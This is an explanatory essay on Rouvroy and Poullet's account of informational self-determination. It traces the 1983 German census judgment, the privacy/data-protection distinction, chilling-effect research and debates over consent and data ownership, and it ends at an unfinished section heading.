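# Rouvroy and Poullet on informational self-determination, self-development and democracy

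## The essay and the German census decision of 1983

Informational self-determination is the right in German constitutional law to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The Federal Constitutional Court named it in December 1983, in a ruling on a national census. In *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*, Rouvroy and Poullet (2009), two legal scholars at the University of Namur in Belgium, return to that ruling to ask what the right is for. They argue that privacy is a legal instrument for keeping people able to reflect, to resist pressure to conform and to deliberate with others, all of which a democracy needs to survive. They therefore see privacy and data protection (the rules on collecting, storing and using information about identifiable people) as means to self-development, the free formation of one's own personality,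 and not as ends in themselves or goods for sale.

Antoinette Rouvroy was a researcher at Namur's centre for information technology and law and had written her doctorate on genetics and political power. Yves Poullet, a professor of law, had headed the centre since its creation in 1979 and had sat on the Belgian data protection authority for twelve years. He also co-edited the book that contains the essay, Gutwirth, Poullet and colleagues' *Reinventing Data Protection?* (2009), which grew out of a conference in Brussels in autumn 2007. That date fits Rouvroy and Poullet's remark that they are writing "twenty-four years after" the decision. According to its announcement, FIDIS's *Reinventing Data Protection* (2007), the conference would review European data protection law and recommend reforms. A French version of the essay, Rouvroy and Poullet's *Le droit à l'autodétermination informationnelle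 et la valeur du développement personnel* (2009), was published in Montréal and runs to 66 pages (157–222), compared with 32 for the English.

### The census and its opponents

West Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the 1983 Census Act unanimously in March 1982 and set the count for 27 April 1983, according to the interim court order reproduced in Humanistische Union's *Einstweilige Anordnung gegen das Volkszählungsgesetz*. According to the official English translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), residents had to give their name, address, date of birth, marital status, nationality and membership of a religious community. They also had to report their main source of income, qualifications, employer's line of business and working hours, as well as how they travelled to work and how long it took. Householders had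 to report the type of heating, the number and use of rooms and, if they rented, the monthly rent. A separate survey of workplaces asked about staff numbers and total wages. Anyone who refused to answer faced a fine.

Little of this was new. In a study of the protests, *"Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted"* (2012), the historian Larry Frohman finds that the 1983 census was smaller in scope than the one of 1970 and that nearly all the controversial provisions were in a single section, § 9, on who could receive the answers. § 9(1) let local authorities compare census returns with the civil registers, the official lists of who lives where, and correct the registers. § 9(2) let the statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to federal and state authorities that needed them for their work. § 9(3) did the same for municipalities, for purposes such as town planning. Removing names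 gave weak protection, since an agency that already held other records on a person could often identify them. The register comparison also gave officials a reason to look for unregistered residents. Frohman reports that Munich offered census takers a premium for each one they found, and doubled it for foreigners.

A boycott movement spread within weeks at the start of 1983, and by early March a coordinating office in Hamburg counted 400 local groups. The movement extended beyond the radical left. In a survey for the Interior Ministry later that year, half of all respondents, and 40 per cent of those who supported the governing conservatives, opposed the census because they feared misuse of their information. On 13 April, two weeks before census day, the Court suspended the count. According to Hamasuna, the authorities had by then selected nearly 600,000 enumerators and spent more than 100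 million marks.

Rouvroy and Poullet write that "diverse associations" brought the challenge, but the judgment lists thirty individuals in six joined cases. They challenged the Act directly, before any official had sent them a form. The Court normally does not allow this, but it made an exception, noting that the authorities were to enforce the Act against the whole population within a very short time.

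### How the Court arrived at the right

The Court quickly rejected the complainants' claims under several specific freedoms. Asking about church membership did not violate freedom of faith, because the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, expressly permits the question in a statutory statistical survey. Asking about heating and rent did not violate the inviolability of the home, which keeps officials and their listening devices out of a dwelling but does not cover information they obtain without entering. Nor did the census violate freedom of expression, because that freedom protects opinions and census answers are only statements of fact.

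That left the general right of personality, which German courts derive from Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, on human dignity, together with Article 2(1), on self-development. Earlier judgments had already suggested that this right lets people decide, in principle, how far to disclose aspects of their personal lives. The Court therefore presented its ruling as a development of settled law. Garnett, in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, argues that it was a larger break, because the Court had to redefine its earlier concepts of personality to reach it.

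The argument starts from a change in technology. Decisions about people once depended on files compiled by hand. With automatic processing, an authority can store personal details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds from any distance and combine them with data from other sources into a partial or almost complete personality profile. The person described has too little control over the profile's accuracy and use.

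The Court then argued that people who cannot tell what others know about them cannot plan or decide freely. Those who worry that unconventional conduct may be permanently recorded will avoid it so as not to attract attention. For example, someone who expects the authorities to record who attends an assembly or joins a citizens' initiative may stay away, and so give up the exercise of a fundamental right. The expectation is enough to cause this, even if nobody misuses the data. The Court cited no research on how often people hold back in this way, relying instead on a plausible account of how a cautious person would reason. According to Frohman, this account came largely from the protesters and the complainants. Spiros Simitis, the privacy commissioner of the state of Hesse, had described how welfare claimants similarly adjusted their conduct in advance to what administrators expected, so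 as not to look deviant.

According to the Court, such self-restraint reduces the individual's chances of development and also harms the common good, because a free and democratic society relies on citizens who act and take part. Rouvroy and Poullet build their theory on the second harm. The Court concluded that, under modern conditions, the free development of personality requires protection against unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of personal data. The general right of personality must therefore include the authority to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's own data.

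If the danger lies in combining data, the content of a single item reveals little about the risk it carries, in a census or elsewhere. The Federal Constitutional Court held that under automatic processing no data can any longer count as insignificant, because an item that looks trivial alone can take on a new meaning next to others. Its significance depends on the purpose for which an authority demands it and on how it can be used and linked. The Hamburg protesters had an example. An address seems harmless, but some young men had registered in West Berlin to avoid military service while living elsewhere, and a comparison of census and register would have exposed them. German lawyers had until then tended to think of privacy in terms of spheres, with more protection for more intimate matters. After the judgment, intimacy was still relevant but could no longer determine alone how much protection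 data needed.

### The limits of the right and the fate of the Act

The Court recognised this right only "in principle". It denied that anyone has absolute or unlimited control over "their" data (the quotation marks are the Court's), because people form their personalities within a community and through communication with others. Information about a person is therefore also a picture of social reality and does not belong to that person exclusively. Individuals must accept restrictions that serve an overriding public interest. Each restriction needs a statutory basis clear enough for citizens to recognise when and how far it applies. It must also be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and must not burden people out of proportion to that purpose. The legislature must also provide organisational and procedural safeguards, including duties to inform people and to delete data, and oversight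 by independent data protection officers.

The Court ruled only on cases in which the state compels people to hand over information. It said nothing definite about companies or about data that people give away voluntarily. Rouvroy and Poullet apply the decision to both, which requires extending the Court's reasoning.

How strictly these conditions apply depends on why the state wants the data. An authority that collects identifiable data for administrative work, such as taxation or social benefits, must have a precise purpose laid down in law and may not stockpile data for purposes yet to be defined. Statistical collection cannot be limited in this way, because a census is meant to serve questions that nobody has asked yet. The Court regarded good statistics as indispensable to a state that wants to steer social and economic development, and it allowed collection for many purposes at once.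 In exchange, it required strict confidentiality, early deletion of names and other identifiers, and anonymisation as soon as possible. It added that the state needs these protections too, since people who distrust a census will not answer it truthfully.

On this basis the Court upheld most of the Act, including § 2 nos. 1 to 7 and §§ 3 to 5, which contain the questions about people, dwellings and workplaces and the duty to answer. It found that the answers would not yield personality profiles so long as nobody linked them to the records of other authorities or introduced a uniform personal identification number. It also accepted that neither a voluntary sample nor existing registers could yet replace a full count. But it required the legislature to add safeguards before any census went ahead. Officials had to tell people of their rights in writing and keep identifying details apart from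 the rest of the form, and census takers could not work in the immediate neighbourhood of their own homes.

The Court declared only § 9(1) to (3) void. It rejected the register comparison in § 9(1) because the same answers would be used for both statistics and administration, which it considered generally incompatible purposes, and because the registration offices would pass the data on to other authorities that citizens could not foresee. The Act forbade officials to use what they learned from the comparison against the person concerned, but the Court thought this ban too weak to repair the defect. It found § 9(2) and (3) too unclear because neither stated whether recipients could use the records for administration or only for statistics. It upheld § 9(4), which allowed transfers for scientific research without names or addresses. Popular accounts often miss these distinctions. Deutschlandmuseum's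 *Stop the census!*, for instance, states that the Court struck down the whole law.

The government held the census in 1987 under a revised law, despite a second boycott. Censuses themselves remained lawful, and in 2018 the Court upheld the legislation for the 2011 census (Federal Statistical Office, *Federal Constitutional Court declares 2011 Census constitutional*, 2018).

### Privacy, data protection and the European texts

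The census case also shows how privacy and data protection differ. An official who forces his way into a flat and writes nothing down invades the tenant's privacy without processing any data. Asking the tenant about heating does not invade the home, but the answer is personal data and needs rules. Rouvroy and Poullet count the home, the body, emotions and relationships among the things privacy protects that cannot be reduced to information. Data protection covers all information about identifiable people, however banal, and also has purposes other than privacy, such as preventing discrimination based on religion or health.

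Paul De Hert and Serge Gutwirth, two of the volume's editors, distinguish privacy from data protection in terms of opacity and transparency. In their scheme, privacy shields the individual from view and prohibits interference by default, while data protection permits processing by default but makes the processor visible and accountable. Rouvroy and Poullet find this distinction too sharp. They reply that both bodies of law serve a person's need to retreat and to take part in social life, and that which tool works best depends on the circumstances.

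European law gave the two ideas separate texts at different times. The oldest is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only in accordance with the law and only where this is necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as national security, the prevention of crime or the protection of the rights of others. Rouvroy and Poullet prefer this test to the American one, which depends on whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", because people expect less privacy as surveillance spreads. The European Court of Human Rights has read Article 8 broadly, applying it to information and requiring states to protect people from other private parties as well as refrain from intruding themselves. In *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007), the court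 found that the monitoring of an employee's telephone calls, emails and internet use had violated Article 8, and held that even a record of the numbers she dialled and the length of her calls could do so.

When the essay appeared, the European Union's main data protection law was Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995 and replaced by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018. The directive required organisations to process personal data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate ground. It also gave people the right to see and correct the data held on them. The directive had a commercial purpose too, the free movement of data within the single market, but Rouvroy and Poullet trace its roots to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention.

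The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, then made privacy and data protection separate rights. Article 7 repeats the right to respect for private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 adds a right to the protection of personal data. Organisations must handle such data fairly and for stated purposes, and they need either the person's consent or another legitimate ground that legislation provides. The article also provides rights of access and correction, and supervision by an independent authority. The Charter became legally binding in December 2009, about half a year after Gutwirth and colleagues published their volume. Rouvroy and Poullet welcomed the wider reach that this status would give data protection, but feared that a free-standing right would make lawyers forget the dignity and autonomy it was meant to serve.

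## Why privacy matters: from self-development to democracy

Rouvroy and Poullet's answer to the question of what data protection is for can be put in five steps:

1. A democracy needs citizens who can resist pressure to conform and who can deliberate with others.
2. Observation, monitoring and profiling (using data to infer or predict a person's traits or behaviour) weaken those abilities.
3. Privacy and data protection help people to keep and develop them.
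4. Privacy and data protection are therefore valuable as means to those abilities, not for their own sake.
5. Since the threats change with technology and society, the law must change with them.

Rouvroy and Poullet describe "autonomic capabilities", which can be reflexive or deliberative. Reflexive capabilities let a person step back from the prevailing view and examine and revise their own preferences, while deliberative ones let people reason together about common rules. Rouvroy and Poullet think a universal theory of privacy is implausible because the capabilities a democracy needs most depend on the society and the period. They follow the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the value of nonconformity. He argued that societies encourage dissent mostly in their own interest, and that privacy relieves people of the real or imagined opinions of others.

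Rouvroy and Poullet describe two ways in which observation does harm. The first is the self-restraint that the Court described in 1983. The second is that a system that constantly records people's choices, behaviour and emotions can make automatic decisions about them and so influence how they live, whether or not they fear being watched. Their example is a Microsoft patent application for wireless sensors with which an employer could track workers all day, recording their facial expressions as well as physical signs such as heart rate and blood pressure.

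The fourth step relies on a distinction between two kinds of value. Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and intermediate value if it is worth having for what it makes possible. Rouvroy and Poullet compare privacy and data protection to an immune system, which must adapt as its surroundings change. They fear that lawmakers who treated data protection as having final value would make the rules too rigid to meet new threats.

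The legal scholar Bart van der Sloot (2014) observes in *Privacy as human flourishing* that writers on privacy almost always treat it as a means, usually to freedom from interference or to autonomy. Rouvroy and Poullet, like the American scholars Priscilla Regan and Paul Schwartz before them, add democracy to these ends. The drawback of their position is that it makes the value of privacy depend on its effects. If secret ballots and laws against firing dissenters protected independent judgment better than data protection did, their argument would support those measures instead. Rouvroy and Poullet cite no evidence that existing data protection rules have made anyone more independent.

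### Data, dignity and autonomy

Rouvroy and Poullet argue that control over personal data is a "necessary but insufficient" precondition of a self-determined life. They reject the reading of "informational self-determination" in which people determine who they are by managing information about themselves. Data are not the building blocks of a self, they argue, because information does not exist until someone expresses or constructs it. Correcting an error in a credit file, for example, does not change someone's personality. The necessary control can only be partial, since the Court denied that anyone has complete control. It is insufficient because a person with full control of their records may still be poor, uneducated or dominated by someone else.

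Rouvroy and Poullet worry that governments increasingly treat data as a substitute for the person. They point to a debate in France over "offering" DNA tests to immigration applicants trying to prove family ties with legal residents. In their view, such policies give more weight to profiles than to applicants' own accounts of their lives.

They also distinguish dignity from autonomy, the two values on which the Court based the right. Following Immanuel Kant, they hold that every human being has dignity unconditionally, because human beings in general are capable of autonomy, whether or not a particular person ever develops that capacity. Autonomy itself comes in degrees, and some people have little aptitude or wish for it. Rouvroy and Poullet compare it to happiness and musical talent, which no state can give people.

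The state also cannot make people autonomous just by leaving them alone. An abandoned child under five is free from all interference, but is hungry, in danger and not autonomous. Rouvroy and Poullet conclude that a "right to be autonomous" makes no more sense than a right to be happy. The American Declaration of Independence proclaims only a right to *pursue* happiness. They think the law can similarly protect the pursuit of autonomy, by restraining those who would interfere and by providing some of the conditions people need. This fits the wording of Article 2(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the free development of personality without promising a result.

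### The American test and its critics

Courts also need a test for when someone has lost privacy. The American one, a "reasonable expectation of privacy", goes back to *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a caller in a phone booth. A defender of the test could reply to Rouvroy and Poullet's complaint about falling expectations that privacy only protects people from being surprised, so those who know about the cameras lose nothing. Rouvroy and Poullet answer with two cases. Nobody who enters a public toilet with openly installed cameras expects privacy, but people would probably still call the filming an invasion of it. Employees who know that their employer is measuring their productivity in real time have also lost something very like privacy.

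Both cases show that warning people does not remove the harm. They are less damaging to American law, because the word "reasonable" lets a judge ask what people are entitled to expect as well as what they do expect. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a robbery obtained Google's location records for phones near the scene. An appeals panel held that the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data he had voluntarily exposed to Google, the kind of result Rouvroy and Poullet feared. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2026 and held that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably thought they could withhold from the government. On this view, expectations formed before a technology arrived still count, so the standard need not fall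 with each new device.

The test remains contested in the United States. Critics have long complained that it depends on the justices' own intuitions about privacy, according to Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*. CyberScoop reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome in *Chatrie* but reasoned differently, citing the words "papers" and "effects" in the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches.

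Rouvroy and Poullet cite Nicole Jacoby's 2006 comparison, *Redefining the Right to Be Let Alone*, to show that German law protects people better. Jacoby's findings were more mixed than Rouvroy and Poullet suggest. The two countries' highest courts reached similar conclusions more often than not, and both gave the home the strongest protection. Jacoby preferred the German approach mainly with the future in mind, because a standard tied to dignity does not change when surveillance technology improves. Rouvroy and Poullet concede that low expectations of privacy do harm in Europe too, since people who no longer expect privacy are less likely to claim it or to refuse consent.

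### Do people under observation hold back?

Rouvroy and Poullet claim that people conform when they are being watched. They took this idea largely from the Court, which had cited no research for it. Social scientists have since studied the idea as "chilling effects", where people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences.

One of the best-known studies, *Chilling Effects* (2016) by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics, such as terrorist groups and their methods, before and after the June 2013 news about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The data covered more than 81 million page views. Traffic fell by nearly 30 per cent, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, and it fell further for the topics that survey respondents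 considered most private. The study's strength is that it records what people did, not what they said they would do. But the news reached everyone at about the same time, so it is hard to rule out other causes of the fall.

A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in autumn 2023. Every three days, participants saw a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, 19 times in all. Each time they had a 70 per cent chance of receiving a version that mentioned the collection of personal data. On abortion, for instance, one version reported new bans in American states, while the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used against them. The researchers then asked participants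 how comfortable they would be giving an opinion on the topic online, and asked them to search for information and, on some topics, to answer a personal question.

The same people were less comfortable after reading about data collection than after reading the other version. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, about half the average gap between men and women. The odds of being comfortable with a search fell by 13 per cent, and with answering the personal question by 23 per cent. These effects are real but small, and some of them may come from the content of the articles, because reading that other women are deleting their apps can give people an example to follow as well as remind them of surveillance.

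Rouvroy and Poullet's argument concerns abilities that people keep or lose over time, so evidence of a passing discomfort is not enough to support it. The experiment provides little evidence of a lasting effect. Participants who saw more of the data-collection articles were somewhat less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. However, most participants saw around 13 of these articles, so the comparison could easily have missed a lasting effect. The experiment also had no unobserved group. Even after the neutral articles, participants scored 3.69 out of 5 on a scale of how closely they felt watched online. Their country's data protection law closely resembles the GDPR, but it has evidently not removed the feeling that the Court wanted to prevent.

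Other results are mixed. Karpa's *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026) reports a survey experiment in Kazakhstan in which perceived surveillance discouraged political expression. Festic and colleagues list several studies with weaker or no effects. In one experiment, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. Another study surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law and found no direct effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, which led them to manage their privacy more carefully and to engage more in politics. That result counts against the view that fear simply silences people, but it supports Rouvroy and Poullet's third step, because those who protected their privacy were able to stay active.

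None of these studies measures whether people's opinions move towards those of the majority, which is what conformity means in the essay. Penney (2025) proposes a theory of chilling effects as conformity in the book *Chilling Effects*, but the experiments so far mostly record reluctance. They also test only the harm from feeling watched. If an automated system steered people without their noticing, they would show no chilling effect.

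### From private to public autonomy

Even strong evidence of self-censorship would show only that surveillance harms the people who censor themselves. Rouvroy and Poullet connect this harm to democracy using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's thesis of co-originality, which holds that private and public autonomy presuppose each other. Private autonomy is the freedom to form and follow one's own plan of life, and public autonomy is the power of citizens to make their laws together.

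For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discussion. Such agreement requires people who have formed their own views, since someone who repeats what an observer wants to hear has not agreed to anything. Public autonomy therefore depends on private autonomy and on the rights that protect it. Private autonomy also depends on public autonomy, because citizens need to make laws together to settle fairly what their private rights should contain. Rouvroy and Poullet discuss this mutual dependence in only a short paragraph and draw mainly on the first claim, writing that self-development is a precondition of real democratic discussion.

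Rouvroy and Poullet present much of this as the Federal Constitutional Court's own view, but the Court claimed less. It mentioned the harm to the common good only after the harm to the individual, and the official English text of its judgment does not refer to Habermas or Kant or use the term "intermediate value". That vocabulary comes from Rouvroy and Poullet, as does the claim that privacy is a "social structural imperative" which citizens may not barter away.

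Rouvroy and Poullet write that, "according to the German Constitutional Court", privacy protects a person's interest in "becoming, being and remaining a person". But their footnote cites the American philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who wrote those words in an essay on privacy and personhood, and the Court's official English text does not contain them. The mistake matters because the phrase is sometimes the most quotable evidence that the judges had a full theory of the self, when they were making an argument about data processing and the Basic Law.

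Rouvroy and Poullet also waver on which value is final. On page 58 they suggest that self-determination is arguably "not an independent value but a tool" for keeping society democratic. On the next page they list it among the final values that privacy serves. In their conclusion they combine individual self-determination and collective deliberation into a single goal, on the grounds that each reinforces the other.

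Co-originality removes part of this tension. If private and public autonomy presuppose each other, neither has to rank above the other, and a law that protects one will often protect both. But the thesis counts against the remark on page 58, because it does not allow private autonomy to be a mere tool of democracy. It also doesn't show that there is only one goal, since two things can depend on each other and still conflict in particular cases. For example, a law that makes the names of political party donors public reduces the donors' privacy and may improve public debate. A court deciding whether such a law is justified has to weigh these two values against each other, and treating them as one would not help it do so.

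### People who stay out of politics

The democratic argument for privacy is weakest for people who never vote, protest or discuss public affairs. If privacy mattered only as a means to deliberation, the state would have less reason to protect a recluse's privacy than an activist's. Cameras in a toilet, one of Rouvroy and Poullet's examples, seem clearly wrong even though they do little obvious damage to anyone's capacity to deliberate.

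Rouvroy and Poullet can reply that people who take no part in politics still benefit from living among others who can dissent, and may wish to take part later. They can add that privacy does more than prepare people for citizenship, since they write that friendship and love need a retreat from the crowd. These replies work only if self-development has value of its own, so they favour the version of the argument on page 59 over the one on page 58. A person with advanced dementia may have no prospect of either deliberating or developing a plan of life. The argument from abilities does not cover such a person, so protection has to rest on dignity, which Rouvroy and Poullet say everyone has but which plays little part in their five steps.

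The case law of the European Court of Human Rights suggests a broader basis for privacy, one that does not depend on an interest in politics. Van der Sloot argues that Article 8 of the Convention began as a protection against arbitrary interference by the state, that the court later added individual autonomy, and that in most of its recent cases it also protects self-expression, personal development and human flourishing. As early as 1976, a decision under Article 8 extended private life to relationships with others, especially emotional ones, through which people develop and fulfil their personality.

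Van der Sloot connects flourishing with virtue ethics, which starts from what it is to live well, and compares it with the Kantian concern for dignity and autonomy that Rouvroy and Poullet share. Flourishing is a wider basis and covers the recluse more easily. But judges who protect it need some idea of what a good life contains, whereas Rouvroy and Poullet leave people to decide that for themselves.

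Sandra Wachter (2017), in *Privacy*, draws on the same case law to argue that privacy has an elevated position among the Convention rights, partly because personal fulfilment has intrinsic value and partly because people need to develop freely before they can use other rights, such as freedom of expression, assembly and the vote. On that account, someone who never uses those political rights still has a full claim to privacy.

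## What follows for consent, ownership of data and the right to data protection

If privacy exists to protect people's ability to shape their own lives, lawyers must still work out which legal tools serve that purpose and whether people may give up those protections for money or convenience. Rouvroy and Poullet begin with the history of the idea, describing seclusion, decisional autonomy and control of information as three "facets" of privacy that scholars long treated as rival definitions.

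### The three facets of privacy

Seclusion is freedom from being watched. Rouvroy and Poullet trace it to an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who wanted to restrain the press and photographers. Warren and Brandeis argued that the law already protected private writings against publication, and that it did so to protect an "inviolate personality", not property. In Europe, seclusion at first meant mainly keeping the state out of people's homes and letters. The feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon pointed out that a state that stays out of family life also leaves victims of domestic violence without help. Rouvroy and Poullet accept this criticism and conclude that the early right protected the family more than the individuals in it.

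Decisional autonomy is the freedom to make fundamental choices about one's own life. Accounts of it usually start with *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against the use of contraceptives by married couples. It was unclear whether the Court wanted to protect marriage itself or the couple's choice. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), on abortion, made clear that the right belonged to the individual, but the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. In *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law* (2026), the German legal scholar Albers writes that the consequences of that reversal are still hard to foresee. The reversal weakens Rouvroy and Poullet's claim that autonomy is the crucial value behind privacy in America as well as in Europe.

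The European Court of Human Rights has extended decisional autonomy by requiring states to help people choose. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), it held that the government had to inform families about the risks from a nearby chemical plant because they needed the information to decide where to live.

Control of information is the newest facet of privacy. The American scholar Alan Westin defined privacy in 1967 as people's claim to determine "when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. Europeans have some of this control through their rights to access and correct their data. Other rules limit what organisations may do with the data, whether or not anyone complains.

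Rouvroy and Poullet treat control over personal data as secondary to seclusion and decisional autonomy. They see data protection as a later tool, which lawmakers developed when computers began to threaten both in new ways. It serves seclusion by restricting the use of sensitive data, such as health records, and by extending the secrecy of letters to email. It serves decisional autonomy by letting people find out what organisations know about them, and by limiting the power this knowledge gives those organisations.

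Rouvroy and Poullet therefore reject De Hert and Gutwirth's scheme, in which privacy shields people while data protection makes power transparent. The ban on processing certain sensitive data is a shield within data protection law, and the court in *Guerra* used the right to privacy to make a government more transparent. De Hert and Gutwirth could reply that they are describing what each body of law usually does. As Mahieu summarizes their view in *The Right of Access to Personal Data* (2021), data protection "mostly" works through transparency, which leaves room for exceptions. Their scheme also gives lawmakers a clear first question, whether to prohibit a new practice or allow it under supervision. Rouvroy and Poullet's case-by-case choice of tools is more flexible but harder for a court to apply.

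### Can people own their data?

Some American scholars want to give people property rights in their personal data, which they could then license or sell. Rouvroy and Poullet object that information about a person is partly made by others. A doctor examines the patient, interprets the symptoms and writes the file, so the file arguably belongs to the doctor as much as to the patient. They also cite the legal scholars Jerry Kang and Benedikt Buchner, who ask whether the customer or the shop owns the knowledge that the customer bought a herbal remedy. Albers similarly criticises lawyers who treat data as an object that people can hold or pass on unchanged, when other people are always interpreting and reworking it.

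This objection refutes the idea that people naturally own all information about themselves, but a legislature could still grant them ownership, since the law already allows several people to own one thing together.

Selling data can also harm people who refuse to sell theirs. Rouvroy and Poullet give no example, but car insurance could provide one. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who install a tracking device. Careful drivers accept, and the insurer then assumes that the others are careless and charges them more. A careful driver who values privacy must then pay more or install the device. The same would happen if the drivers shared their data for nothing, so the example supports limits on how insurers use data more than it supports a ban on selling it.

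Finally, Rouvroy and Poullet argue that dignity has no price. Because the Federal Constitutional Court tied informational self-determination to dignity, they think its decision suggests that personal data should by default be inalienable on the market, meaning that people may not sell their rights over it. They also cite the American legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin's warning of a "domino" effect, in which people who see a price on something gradually lose the ability to value it in any other way.

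The Court never considered whether people may sell their data, and scholars disagree about what its decision implies. Albers argues that the Court modelled the right partly on property, by letting individuals decide on the disclosure and use of their data. She thinks the passage denying anyone absolute control over "their" data explains only why statutes may restrict the right. Mahieu, who is closer to Rouvroy and Poullet, reads the decision as a demand for limited and transparent data flows that leave people free to develop. Rouvroy and Poullet concede in a footnote that the Court's reliance on dignity may reflect German history, which makes it a weak basis for a Europe-wide rule.

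Property rights in personal data need not lead to a market in it. Westin proposed treating personal information as property because the US Constitution guarantees due process, or fair procedure, to people whose property the government wants to take. According to Mahieu, Westin wanted to give people more protection, not to create a trade in data.

### Why consent is not enough

A law can reject the idea that people own their data and still let them give up their protection by consenting. Rouvroy and Poullet think the wording of Article 8 of the EU Charter encourages this, because it names consent as a basis for processing without adding that consent may be insufficient. They observe that websites build requests for consent into ordinary transactions, so agreeing becomes hard to distinguish from using the site. Companies also reward consent with discounts or lottery tickets, or refuse to serve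 people who withhold it.

The two sides are also unequal, because the company knows what it plans to do with the data, while the customer knows little and often has no power to negotiate. Once the company passes the data on, the customer can hardly check whether the next recipient keeps to the original terms. The data may also concern friends or relatives who never consented.

Rouvroy and Poullet think better information, collective lawsuits and technical labels attached to the data could solve some of these problems, but they are less hopeful about economic inequality. Their main legal point is that consent was never sufficient under the 1995 directive, because a court could still find the processing disproportionate to its purpose. Society therefore still has an interest in how data are processed after a person has consented.

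Later work on how people make decisions supports Rouvroy and Poullet's doubts. Lazaro and Le Métayer (2015), working at Namur and at the French computing institute Inria, examined the European Commission's promise to put people "in control" of their data. They cite research suggesting that people who publish information themselves overestimate their control over who will see it. Most people also keep the default settings in complicated areas they do not understand. Even a perfectly informed person loses technical control once they hand over the data, because nobody can fully guarantee what the recipient will do with it. A person can also exercise control and have no privacy left, by freely publishing everything about themselves.

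Lazaro and Le Métayer want to keep individual rights, but they think these rights work only with collective and technical support. One of their examples is a smart electricity meter that calculates the bill inside the customer's home and sends the supplier only the amount due. This protects customers without requiring them to read a policy or make a choice. Such a meter fits Rouvroy and Poullet's view of data protection as a condition for self-development better than a consent form does, although someone still has to require companies to install it.

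### The objection from paternalism

A critic could object that this treats adults like children, since it is not clear why the state should overrule people who prefer a discount to their privacy. The objection is awkward for Rouvroy and Poullet because they themselves call it unacceptable for the law to interfere, for a capable person's own good, with that person's free and fully conscious choice. They also accept that disclosing information is sometimes in a person's best interests.

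One of Rouvroy and Poullet's two replies is that the law need respect only choices that are really autonomous, which they say requires freedom from physical, mental or economic coercion. Much online consent arguably fails this test. But the reply does not cover a wealthy, well-informed person who sells their browsing history for fun.

The better reply is that the restriction protects other people. Democracies do not let citizens sell their votes, even when buyer and seller agree, because the sale harms everyone else. If privacy is similarly a condition of free public debate, a ban on selling it is no more paternalistic. But the harm is harder to see than with a bought vote, because one person's browsing history does little to public debate. The harm comes only when millions of people sell, so Rouvroy and Poullet need evidence about the combined effect.

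The reply also shows that calling data protection an intermediate value is not enough to justify the ban, since people sell many things that are useful only as means, such as tools. Other people's interest in keeping the protection could justify a ban.

### An illustration: a free service in return for tracking

Rouvroy and Poullet mention services that depend on consent but do not work through a case, so the following example only illustrates how their reasoning might apply. Suppose a free video app records what its users watch, follows them across other websites and chooses advertisements accordingly. A user taps "accept" to watch a film.

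Rouvroy and Poullet's reasoning would first raise doubts about the user's consent. The user wanted to watch the film, and the app allowed that only if they agreed to the tracking. If their friends all use the app to share videos, refusing also means being left out.

Even if the consent is genuine, the tracking must be proportionate. The company needs some data to play the film and has a legitimate interest in earning money. But it could show advertisements related to the film without following anyone across the web. If these earned enough to keep the app running, the tracking would be hard to justify.

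The tracking should also be judged by its effect on people's abilities. A record of the political videos users watch could make them more cautious about what they choose, and advertisers could use it to influence them. As more people accept tracking, others will have more difficulty finding services without it. On this reasoning, the company should offer the app without tracking, though it could still charge for it or show advertisements that don't use tracking.

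Suppose a company charges a monthly fee to users who refuse tracking, an arrangement known as "consent or pay". Users who can afford the fee have a real alternative to being tracked. But the fee also puts a price on privacy, and poorer users are the most likely to give theirs up. Rouvroy and Poullet's concern about economic pressure would count against a high fee, as would their argument for inalienability, which also applies to the exchange however low the fee is.

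EU law has moved only part of the way towards this position. Under the GDPR, courts must consider whether a company makes its service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must be able to refuse such processing and still use the service, though the company may charge them "an appropriate fee" if necessary.

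The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was stricter in an opinion of April 2024. It said that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and payment, and advised them to consider a free version without behavioural advertising. It also said that personal data is not a tradeable commodity, which is close to Rouvroy and Poullet's view. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its "consent or pay" model under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose less personalised advertising from January 2026. None of these decisions bans "consent or pay" outright.

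### Does data protection need a right of its own?

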